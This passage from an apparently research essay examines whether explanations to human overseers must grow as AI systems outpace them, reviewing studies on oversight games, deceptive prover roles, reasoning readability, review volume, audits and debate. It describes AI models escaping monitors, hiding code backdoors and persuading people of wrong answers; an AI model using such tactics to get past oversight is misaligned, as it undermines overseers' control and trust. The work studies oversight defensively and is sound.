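The main comparison used 58 people from an online marketplace who had middling scores on a first test. Half practised on nine positions and learned only which moves were right. The other half also saw the explanations. Everyone then took a second test.

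- For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference.
- For wins in two moves, people who had seen the explanations did better than those who had not (p = 0.028).
- For wins in three moves, people did worse after seeing the explanations (p = 0.005).

Building on Michie's idea, Ai and colleagues explain this with two limits, which they call a cognitive window. One limit concerns learning, which they model as a search through possible sets of rules. With m templates for a rule, p basic concepts and at most j conditions in each rule, there are m^n × p^((1+j)n) possible sets of n rules. In this game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each added rule multiplies the number of possible sets by 32.

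| Rules in the explanation | Possible sets of rules |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group rarely gave more than two rules, and a group of German university students rarely gave more than four. The researchers took these figures as the groups' limits. The seven-rule strategy exceeds both, and according to them, people who learn only part of it play worse than people who work things out for themselves. A second limit is that an explanation helps only if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly, which is why nobody needed help to win in one move.

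The evidence for the exact limits is thin. They come from the same experiment they are meant to explain, only 13 students took part, and earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The model also treats people who have just read the rules as if they still had to search for them. The harm is more informative than the exact limits, because it suggests that an overseer given a longer explanation than they can absorb may decide worse than one given none.

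The limit of two to four new rules applies to a single session of under an hour, and people may learn more over several sessions. At four rules a session, learning the 40 steps needed in the earlier example when lemmas are reused would take ten sessions. Ai and colleagues suggest splitting complex strategies into smaller lessons. A follow-up paper, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), studies how the order of lessons affects understanding.

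### Small models with strong teachers

Experiments on people rarely vary the gap in ability between teacher and student, because there are few grandmasters and their time is expensive. Researchers can vary it easily with AI models. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, had teacher models write solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and trained smaller models to imitate them. One comparison was between short solutions and long ones, which contained more checking and reconsidering. Another was between solutions from a small teacher (3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) and a large one (72 billion). The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for one family of students.

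| Student's parameters | Short solutions | Long solutions | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions and a weak teacher, and the largest did better with long solutions and a strong one. Prior knowledge also seemed to matter, since a 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialised in mathematics had less trouble with the harder material. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 with a mix of one long solution for every four short ones, which was higher than with either kind alone.

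This seems to suggest that a wider gap makes a teacher's reasoning less useful to a weak student, but a later re-examination makes the result much harder to interpret. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) also tested the students before any training and found that in most cases the training had lowered their scores. The original comparison was therefore largely between more and less harmful training. It had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage of solving more problems.

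Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and trained the students on each teacher's solutions to all the problems it had solved. This time, training usually helped. Where it did, the smallest students learned more from the weaker teacher on eight of 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, but on only two of ten when they differed in the length of their reasoning. When one teacher was much better at a task, its students did at least as well as the other's. Their advantage came mostly from having more correct solutions to copy, and largely disappeared when both teachers supplied the same number. Most results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the individual counts are rough. Later work summarised in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) still finds that small students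 learn better from short solutions and do not always gain from the strongest teacher.

A small model is only a partial stand-in for a person. It learns by adjusting its parameters to imitate thousands of solutions, which can damage abilities it already had. It can also copy a teacher's style without the substance. Li and colleagues found that training on long solutions or a large teacher's solutions mostly changed how often students used words such as "wait" and "but". A person reads a few examples, asks about any step that makes no sense, and seldom loses existing skills in the process. The tests also required students to solve problems alone, whereas an overseer only has to judge a proposal. On a task closer to oversight, debate led people, but not weaker models, to correct their judgements.

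### Overseers who learn less

So far the overseer's knowledge has grown or stayed the same, but it can also fall behind if people stop doing the work that taught them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

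The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). Anthropic reports the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, though 4.15 points is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The largest difference was in debugging, or seeing that code is wrong and working out why, which is much of what an overseer of AI-written code has to do. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think that is how they learned.

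Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65, and two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may have been better learners anyway. Still, the high scorers had used the assistant to learn, which suggests that the same tool can narrow or widen the gap depending on how people use it.

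The quiz came straight after about half an hour of work, and it showed that people failed to gain a skill, not that they lost one. Some evidence suggests that people can gain skills by working with AI. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 per cent described taking on work that had been beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. But these are self-reports, and a developer can complete unfamiliar work with an assistant without being able to tell whether it is right.

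Explanations get longer when overseers know less, just as they do when the system improves. "The gauges upstream show saturated soil" is one step for an operator who has read gauges for twenty years. A successor who has always relied on the system to read them may need to be told what saturation is and why it matters, so the same request takes more steps to explain even though the system has not changed.

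AI systems may produce more AI research than people can keep up with before they produce research too difficult for people to understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. The team would need a deep understanding of the design and of how the code behaves, but would not have to explain the inner workings of a model that nobody in the field understands. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for checking leading AI developers that already requires such understanding for work to continue. Audits repeated over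 several years would also show whether the people in charge are coming to understand more or less of what their systems produce.

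## How oversight and readability change as models get stronger

Even if overseers keep all their skills, the capability gap widens whenever systems improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a wider gap affects oversight by having AI models of unequal ability play games against each other. One model, called the guard, acts as the overseer, and the other, called Houdini, tries to defeat it.

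### Oversight as a game

Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise the results. A guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give each side a 50 per cent chance. A guard rated 200 points lower than Houdini wins about 24 per cent of games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent. Each model has one rating as a guard and another as Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared both with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

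They expected skill at any one game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level a player is hopeless, and small gains in ability make no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Above that level, skill rises steadily with ability. Eventually it stops rising because there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

A counting game showed all three stages. Players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and the first to say 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because every possible reply leaves 21 within reach. By the same reasoning, the earlier numbers to aim for are 11, 6 and 1. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings levelled off once they found this strategy.

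Four other games were closer to real oversight:

- In Mafia, five players try to identify a sixth who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model narrates what happens.

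Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did in every game except Backdoor Code. In that game, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because they more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had produced it.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen in a chain of oversight, which they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. This could keep explanations for people short, because people would have to follow only the first and weakest system, but it works only if every check in the chain succeeds.

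For example, suppose a guard is 400 points better at the game than an equally capable Houdini, and each gains one point in the game for every point of general ability. The final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Links in the chain | Capability gap at each link | Chance that one link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
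| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Shorter links are each less likely to fail, but adding links gives the chain more places to fail. In this case, a chain of four links is the most reliable, and it still fails two-thirds of the time.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their experiments and the best number of links to estimate the chance of successful oversight at a capability gap of 400 points. It was 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. Debate's figure is much higher than the others only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the system under oversight gets stronger.

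These estimates are calculated from fitted lines and assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line without reaching the upper plateau. The models played only single games, never a whole chain. The researchers told the models to play the hostile role, and a system that was actually hostile might behave differently. They describe the games as simplified, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

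### What a lost game reveals about explanations

A falling success rate does not measure explanation length. The reviewer in Backdoor Code sees only the program and receives no explanation. The shortest explanation of a hidden fault may be one sentence pointing to the faulty line, even if no reviewer can find that line alone, but an opponent who wants to win has no reason to provide it.

Oversight and readability are more closely connected when the exchange has a fixed length. If a judge reads three rounds of debate and makes more mistakes as the debaters improve, three rounds are no longer enough to maintain the old error rate. The judge would need more rounds, or no number of rounds would help. This did not happen in the main debate experiment, where the judge's ability affected the results but the debaters' ability made almost no difference. That result fits the bounded regime, in which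 explanations do not grow without limit, but the evidence is weak because the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions to which people already know the answers.

The counting game fits it too. Its winning strategy takes a sentence or two to explain, and a player who has learned it does no worse against a far more capable opponent. Few real tasks are so simple, and results from the four oversight games didn't clearly show where their upper plateaus begin, or whether they have any.

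### Correct answers that people struggled to check

Researchers have also tested whether people can follow what a model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

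Paid reviewers had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Before the training, they could reliably tell the model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Afterwards, they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where an overseer matters most.

The researchers then trained the model to be checkable as well as correct. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. The large model earned rewards in an honest role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a deceptive role for incorrect solutions that convinced it, which forced the verifier to keep learning what mistakes look like. After several rounds, people could judge the large model's honest solutions as well as they had judged its early ones, and it solved far more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained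 for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

They also varied the gap in computing power between the two models. Training went about equally well with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. With a verifier that had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. They could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but suspected that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all. If so, this method stops working beyond a certain capability gap.

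The problems stayed at school level throughout, so the mathematics did not require unreadable solutions. Short explanations existed, but training gave the model no incentive to write them. Unreadable text is therefore weak evidence that explanations must keep growing as systems become more capable. The training also relied on known answers, which overseers of a more capable system often lack.

### One model and three verdicts

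Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Three later studies examined such reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and other models, and they seem to disagree about how readable it is.

The most favourable results come from Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model grade the reasoning behind correct answers to hard questions. It graded legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained every step the user would need to reach the same answer). DeepSeek-R1 scored 99 per cent for legibility and 98 per cent for coverage. The other four models each scored at least 97 per cent for legibility and 95 per cent for coverage.

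In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 participants answers to questions about the timing of events. Each participant saw one of four kinds of reasoning, so 25 people rated each kind. On a five-point scale, DeepSeek-R1's own text scored about 3.5 for how well people understood it, and summaries of under 100 words scored about 4.5. Participants also found the original text more mentally demanding, rating it 4.65 for mental effort compared with 2.87 for the summaries. Yet training on the original text worked best for three of the four smaller models tested.

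In the third study, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used two small, weak AI models as the readers. They gave these models progressively longer opening sections of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was the third most helpful of 12 models' by this measure, but it was also the second longest.

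These results are compatible. DeepSeek-R1 writes down nearly every step, which satisfies an AI grader and helps a weak model, but the length tires people. Emmons and colleagues deliberately ignored length and dead ends, so a text could get full marks for coverage with 50 steps or 50,000. Their scores therefore show that the necessary steps are present, but not how many steps an overseer would have to read.

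Summaries are an obvious remedy, and participants also rated them higher than the original text for having no major gaps and for agreeing with the facts provided. But these ratings reflect impressions, and Bhambri and colleagues did not test whether participants could spot a mistake. A different AI model wrote the summaries, and people who saw a summary did not see the original, so a smooth summary that left out a faulty step could still have rated highly.

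### Whether stronger models are harder to follow

Roytburg and colleagues also compared helpfulness with accuracy across more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning. They report a weak negative correlation of −0.39, which suggests that more accurate models write reasoning that helps weaker models less. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. Its reasoning was also among the more concise, and concise reasoning can leave out steps that only a strong reader can fill in.

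Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1, which ranked near the top on both, are clear exceptions. The overall rankings of the 12 models imply a correlation of only about −0.17, and with so few models neither figure is good evidence of a general trend. No model ranked in the top three on all the measures, which included length and repetition.

Developers' reports suggest that the readability of reasoning is declining in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, monitors can learn less from that model's reasoning than from its predecessor's, although the newer model did better in alignment tests.

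People disagree about why models' reasoning becomes harder to read. Under the post *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter quotes a count of OpenAI models' reasoning in which non-Latin characters made up 0.55 per cent of the text from GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. One side argues that rewarding models only for right answers makes their wording drift away from ordinary English unless developers prevent it. If another company's model writes clearly, its developer may have trained it to do so without disclosing it.

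The other side replies that OpenAI's o3 and its relatives produce the strangest text, while more capable models from many other companies write nearly normal English. On this view, the strangeness comes from how OpenAI trained its models and has little to do with their ability. Both sides accept that o3's text became stranger after later safety training, so training choices matter. Determining whether ability also matters would require training details that companies rarely publish.

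Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate argument for its answer, which would avoid the trade-off between accuracy and readability. The overseer would judge the argument on its merits, without knowing whether it reflects how the model reached the answer. That may be enough for a mathematical solution, but it is less reassuring when the overseer needs to know what the system is trying to do.

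### More code than people can review

A readable explanation doesn't help if nobody has time to read it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output will overwhelm overseers well before its difficulty does. They cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026. Under the definition used, a person supervises this work and approves the results, but can do both without understanding the work.

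To see whether human attention is keeping up, researchers studied public software projects on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to code and others review them. They looked at 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that do notable work on AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents commonly wrote code, with the nine months to June 2026. By the final quarter, they could detect AI use in 17 per cent of proposed changes. The true share is higher, because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor was submitting 183 per cent more code than in early 2024.

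The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published numbers of changes, lines and comments. High-volume accounts are those with at least 300 accepted changes in any quarter of the study.

| Accepted changes | Share reviewed by another person | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, ordinary accounts | 77% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
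| June 2026, no AI use detected | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI use detected | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |
| June 2026, high-volume accounts | 20% | 0.80 | 732 | 0.59 |

Reviewers' comments per line fell by more than half, but their comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the decline in comments per line therefore comes from changes getting larger. Reviewers left as many comments on a change with detectable AI use as on one without.

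The figure for high-volume accounts needs more caution. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only a fifth in June 2026, but the sample gained many new projects in between. In projects that were active throughout, the share was still 44 per cent in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues also did not check what these accounts submitted or whether they used AI.

In these data, the amount of code per reviewer's comment has more than doubled, but comments are an imperfect sign of attention. A reviewer who understands a change may have nothing to say about it, and automated reviewers may have taken over the routine remarks. The line counts also include software-generated files that nobody is expected to read, and public projects may differ from the private work of leading AI companies. The data don't measure how hard the code is to understand, so they can't show that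 overseers will have too much code to review before the code becomes too difficult for them to understand.

### Twelve minutes, 160 times a day

Even if explanations at the reservoir stop growing, reviewing them all could take more time than an operator has. Suppose that no gate decision ever needs more than 12 steps to explain, however capable the system becomes. At one minute a step, an operator can judge 40 decisions in an eight-hour day. The first system adjusts the gates ten times a day. Later systems control more gates at more dams and make smaller, more frequent adjustments, which could bring the total above 40 a day.

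| Decisions a day | Hours of explanation | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 8 | 1 |
| 160 | 32 | 4 |
| 2,560 | 512 | 64 |

The water agency can hire more operators, at least for a while. Extra staff help when there are too many explanations to read, but not when the explanations are too hard to understand, because 64 people who cannot follow an argument are no better off than one.

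The agency could also approve rules instead of single decisions. A rule such as keeping the lake between 96 and 98 metres might cover a thousand adjustments. But the operator has to judge how the rule would work in every kind of weather, including storms that have never happened, so the rule takes longer to explain than any one adjustment. Grouping decisions saves time only if they have enough in common.

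A third option is to check a random sample. If a quarter of the day's 160 decisions are unsound, a sample of 40 will almost certainly include some of them, but if only one is unsound, the sample will miss it three times out of four.

### Testing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues also use sampling in their proposed comprehension audits, in which developers explain AI-assisted work to independent auditors. If developers would fail to explain a quarter of all projects, auditing 17 projects at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on one in 20, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance.

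The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody can study for it. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no one has to understand all of it. A failure pauses every release that depends on the work, and repeated failures can force a company to withdraw earlier releases.

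The proposal gives an invented example of what auditors might find. A team has built a program that runs experiments, scores them and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any experiment that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, the team finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with typical values. An unfinished experiment could therefore be ranked best, and nobody in the room knows whether one ever has been. Colleagues had reviewed every change to the program, and all the usual measures of quality looked good.

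In that example, the missing fact takes one sentence to state, and the team failed because nobody had looked. This supports the argument that oversight can fail because of volume even when explanations are short. But Bodkin and colleagues wrote the example with an AI model's help to illustrate their method, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

No company has yet tried the audits. The proposed pilot would examine 22 pieces of work over three months and take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours for each piece. Company staff would spend about 150 hours in total. If a company's output doubled and the number of audits stayed the same, the auditors would be just as likely to detect a widespread loss of understanding, because that depends on the size of the sample, but their chance of examining any particular dangerous change would halve.

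## What evidence would show which view is right

Choosing between the three views requires measuring how explanation length changes as the capability gap widens. Audits can show only whether people understand a system's work today. As with long proofs, finding a short explanation refutes the claim that none exists, but failing to find one is weak evidence for that claim.

### Why long explanations are only upper limits

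Computer science has an exact version of this problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Ordinary compression software finds no pattern in a million digits of pi, but a program of a few lines can print them. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives a proof that no program can compute this shortest length for every file. In outline, if a program of one million bits could do it, a slightly longer program could search for the first file whose complexity is above two million bits and print it. That program would reproduce the file in not much more than a million bits, which contradicts the file's complexity being above two million.

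A computer can still approach the shortest length from above by running more and more programs for longer and keeping the shortest one that prints the file. According to *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008), this search reaches the minimum in a finite time, but nobody can put a limit on that time in advance. In general, nobody can tell when the search has reached the minimum either. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that finding a description sets an upper limit on complexity but does not, in general, prove that the description is the best one. Vitányi is more hopeful about everyday data, which probably contain few hidden patterns like the digits of pi, so a good compressor may get close to the minimum. The same may be true of everyday decisions, but that is an assumption.

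The theorem applies to programs, not operators, but nobody can try every possible explanation on an operator, who would learn something from the first one. The explanation lengths measured so far are therefore upper limits on the length needed. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis set a limit of 17.5 million lines, and a rewrite lowered it within five days.

This makes the bounded regime easier to support than the growing regime. If measured lengths stay flat while the gap widens, and the overseers' decisions are well founded, the true lengths cannot exceed the measured ones. If measured lengths rise, either the shortest explanations are getting longer or the systems are failing to find the shortest ones.

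### Sandwiching

The nearest existing design is "sandwiching", which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge the result. For example, people who cannot code might supervise a model that writes code, and software engineers would check how well they did. Cotra also wanted researchers to show that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, which is close to asking whether explanations are bounded.

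Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version using multiple-choice questions with known answers. People chatted with a model before answering either specialised exam questions or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to look through.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
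|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. But each group had only four people, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each who did far better than the rest without help. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer can count on. The combined votes were overconfident too, and when a vote on an exam question was 99 per cent confident, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

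*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its overseers can.

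Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model was right 75 per cent of the time. After questioning it, 192 people were right 71 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. In a second experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online. They became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, and were no more accurate than ten people who never saw those answers.

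Debate has had better results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two AI debaters each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most 600 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while advice from a single AI did not improve it. Even after debate, judges were wrong about four times in ten, which is too often for overseeing a dam. Some judges answered a related question that the debate had not covered, which is a better test of understanding. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

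*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwich design to people who want software but lack the expertise to check it. Like the earlier experiments, it measures how close non-experts come to expert performance, but not how much explanation they need.

### A study that fixes the error rate

A more direct test would fix the error rate and measure how much explanation overseers need to reach it at many different capability gaps. The following design is a proposal that nobody has carried out, and all its numbers are invented.

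The experiment uses a simulated reservoir because a simulator can show which proposals turn out well even when no expert could have known. The four groups of overseers are newcomers, people with a week's training, working operators and hydrologists. Five AI systems, from weak to strong, explain the proposals to them. The people and AI systems first manage the same storms alone. Their results place them all on a single rating scale, like the one Engels and colleagues used, and give a capability gap for each of the 20 pairings of overseer group and AI system.

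All the pairings then face the same new storms, but each system makes its own proposals. If every system had to defend the same proposal, the shortest explanation could not get longer, because a stronger system could always repeat a weaker one's explanation. Explanations can grow only if stronger systems make better proposals that rest on less familiar reasons. The strongest system should also explain the weaker systems' proposals, so researchers can tell a poor explainer from a proposal that is hard to explain.

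Each explanation is limited to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps. Other people at the same skill level as the overseers check the steps, and the system has to break up any statement they cannot judge. No overseer sees the same storm twice. The measured length is the lowest limit at which overseers approve at most 5 per cent of bad proposals and refuse at most 10 per cent of good ones. Further tests between that limit and the one below can make the measurement more precise.

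The study needs both error rates because lowering one can raise the other. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who reviews a claim through a series of checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and the person wrongly fails a true claim on 2 per cent of checks. Five checks let through 3 per cent of false claims and reject just under 10 per cent of true ones, which meets both targets. If the person wrongly fails a true claim on 3 per cent of checks, five checks reject 14 per cent of true claims and four let through 6 per cent of false ones, so no number of checks meets both targets. The study has to report such cases as having no known length, because dropping them would hide the hardest explanations.

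To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the targets, researchers need at least 59 bad proposals with no wrongful approvals and 29 good ones with no wrongful refusals, for each pairing and each limit. That makes 12,320 judgements. At one minute a step, they would take about 7,450 hours, or a little under four working years. A few hundred participants could share the work.

### What the curves would look like

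The table gives invented results for one group of overseers as the systems they oversee get stronger. The first explanation is what a system gives straight away, and the shortened explanation is what remains after several teams have tried to improve it.

| Gap in rating points | First explanation, either regime | Shortened, bounded regime | Shortened, growing regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 steps | 6 steps | 6 steps |
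| 200 | 20 steps | 11 steps | 12 steps |
| 400 | 40 steps | 13 steps | 24 steps |
| 800 | 80 steps | 14 steps | 48 steps |

The first explanations are identical in both regimes, so a study that measured only those could not tell the regimes apart. In the growing regime, shortening removes 40 per cent of the steps at every gap. In the bounded regime, it removes 40 per cent at the smallest gap and more than 80 per cent at the largest, because most of the extra length was unnecessary.

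The rows can be compared only if the overseers stay the same. Using less knowledgeable overseers also widens the gap between them and the system, but newcomers mostly lack knowledge that textbooks already explain well, so short explanations for them might only reflect a century of good teaching. But a system far more capable than any hydrologist may rely on things that nobody has ever had to teach.

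### Keeping persuasion and hidden work out of the count

An overseer's approval of an explanation is a poor sign that they understand it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant and then answered again. When they never found out the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that was always right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) raises the same concern about conspiracy theories.

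About two-thirds of the proposals in the study should therefore be bad, and the systems should defend them as convincingly as they can within the same limits. Overseers should not learn the outcomes until the end, because feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues taught people which assistants to trust, which is useful but unrelated to following an explanation. Some sessions should contain very few bad proposals, as real work presumably would. If 95 per cent of proposals are good, an overseer who approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time but still lets through every bad one.

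*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. A test should therefore give some overseers a short explanation padded to the length of a long one. If they decide as well as those who read the real long explanation, its extra steps did not help. The test should also control for tone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive explanations were, and measured how often people followed the AI separately from how often they were right.

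The training overseers need has to count as part of the explanation. Suppose four successive systems each explain a decision in only 12 steps, but their overseers first need courses of 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 steps. The 12-step explanations alone would suggest that explanation length is bounded. With each course spread over 100 decisions, the total rises from 12.5 steps per decision for the first system to 14, 20 and 44 for the next three.

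Several independent teams with equal budgets should try to shorten each explanation. Some of them should start from scratch, because trimming can stall early, as it did with the Riemann proof. New overseers should then test each shortened explanation again, because the shortest one to pass the first test may have passed by luck.

Researchers should choose the storms at random before anyone looks at them, because famous problems attract far more effort than ordinary ones and researchers prefer examples they can teach. The AlphaZero teaching study, for example, kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so it could not show how often teaching is impossible.

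### Results that should change minds

People who expect explanations to keep growing should become much less confident if the shortened length, with training included, stays near 14 steps up to a gap of 800 points. The stronger systems' proposals would also have to be clearly better than those of the weaker systems, since a system can keep its explanations short by proposing only simple things. People who still expect growth could reply that it starts at wider gaps, but they should then say how wide, so that a later study can check.

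If explanations keep doubling in length as the capability gap grows, even after being shortened, people who expect short explanations should lose some but not all confidence, because another team might still find shorter ones. It would count more against their view if overseers could hear every decision-relevant fact in ten steps but had to read hundreds more to tell good proposals from bad ones. The facts would be brief, as they predict, but overseers would need a long explanation to justify believing them.

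Testing the third view requires an extra group of overseers, who judge debates or run certificates instead of following explanations. On this view, the full arguments can grow to any length while the human part stays the same size and both error rates stay steady. If overseers who judge one disputed step approve 4 per cent of bad proposals at a gap of 100 points and 20 per cent at 800, that would be evidence against the view. The debaters must be free to use obfuscated arguments, or the test will be too easy.

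These overseers should also answer questions about related storms and explain the proposals without AI help, as in the audits that Bodkin and colleagues suggest. If they failed, that would show how much an agency gives up by relying on checks alone. It would not count against the third view, which doesn't claim that overseers will understand the proposals.

### Beyond the largest gap

Even a very good study leaves the future uncertain, because many curves can pass through the same points. For example, the two formulas below differ only by the term (g/1,600)³, where g is the gap, and both match the bounded column of the earlier table after rounding.

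| Gap (g) | 15 − 900/g | 15 − 900/g + (g/1,600)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 800 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 3,200 | 14.7 | 22.7 |
| 6,400 | 14.9 | 78.9 |

At a gap of 800 points, the two explanations differ by a tenth of a step, which is too little for any experiment on people to detect, but at 6,400 points one is five times as long as the other. Wider gaps are also harder to measure. The weaker side wins about one contest in 100 at 800 points and about one in 10,000 at 1,600, so researchers would have to estimate wide gaps by adding up smaller ones, and the errors would add up too.

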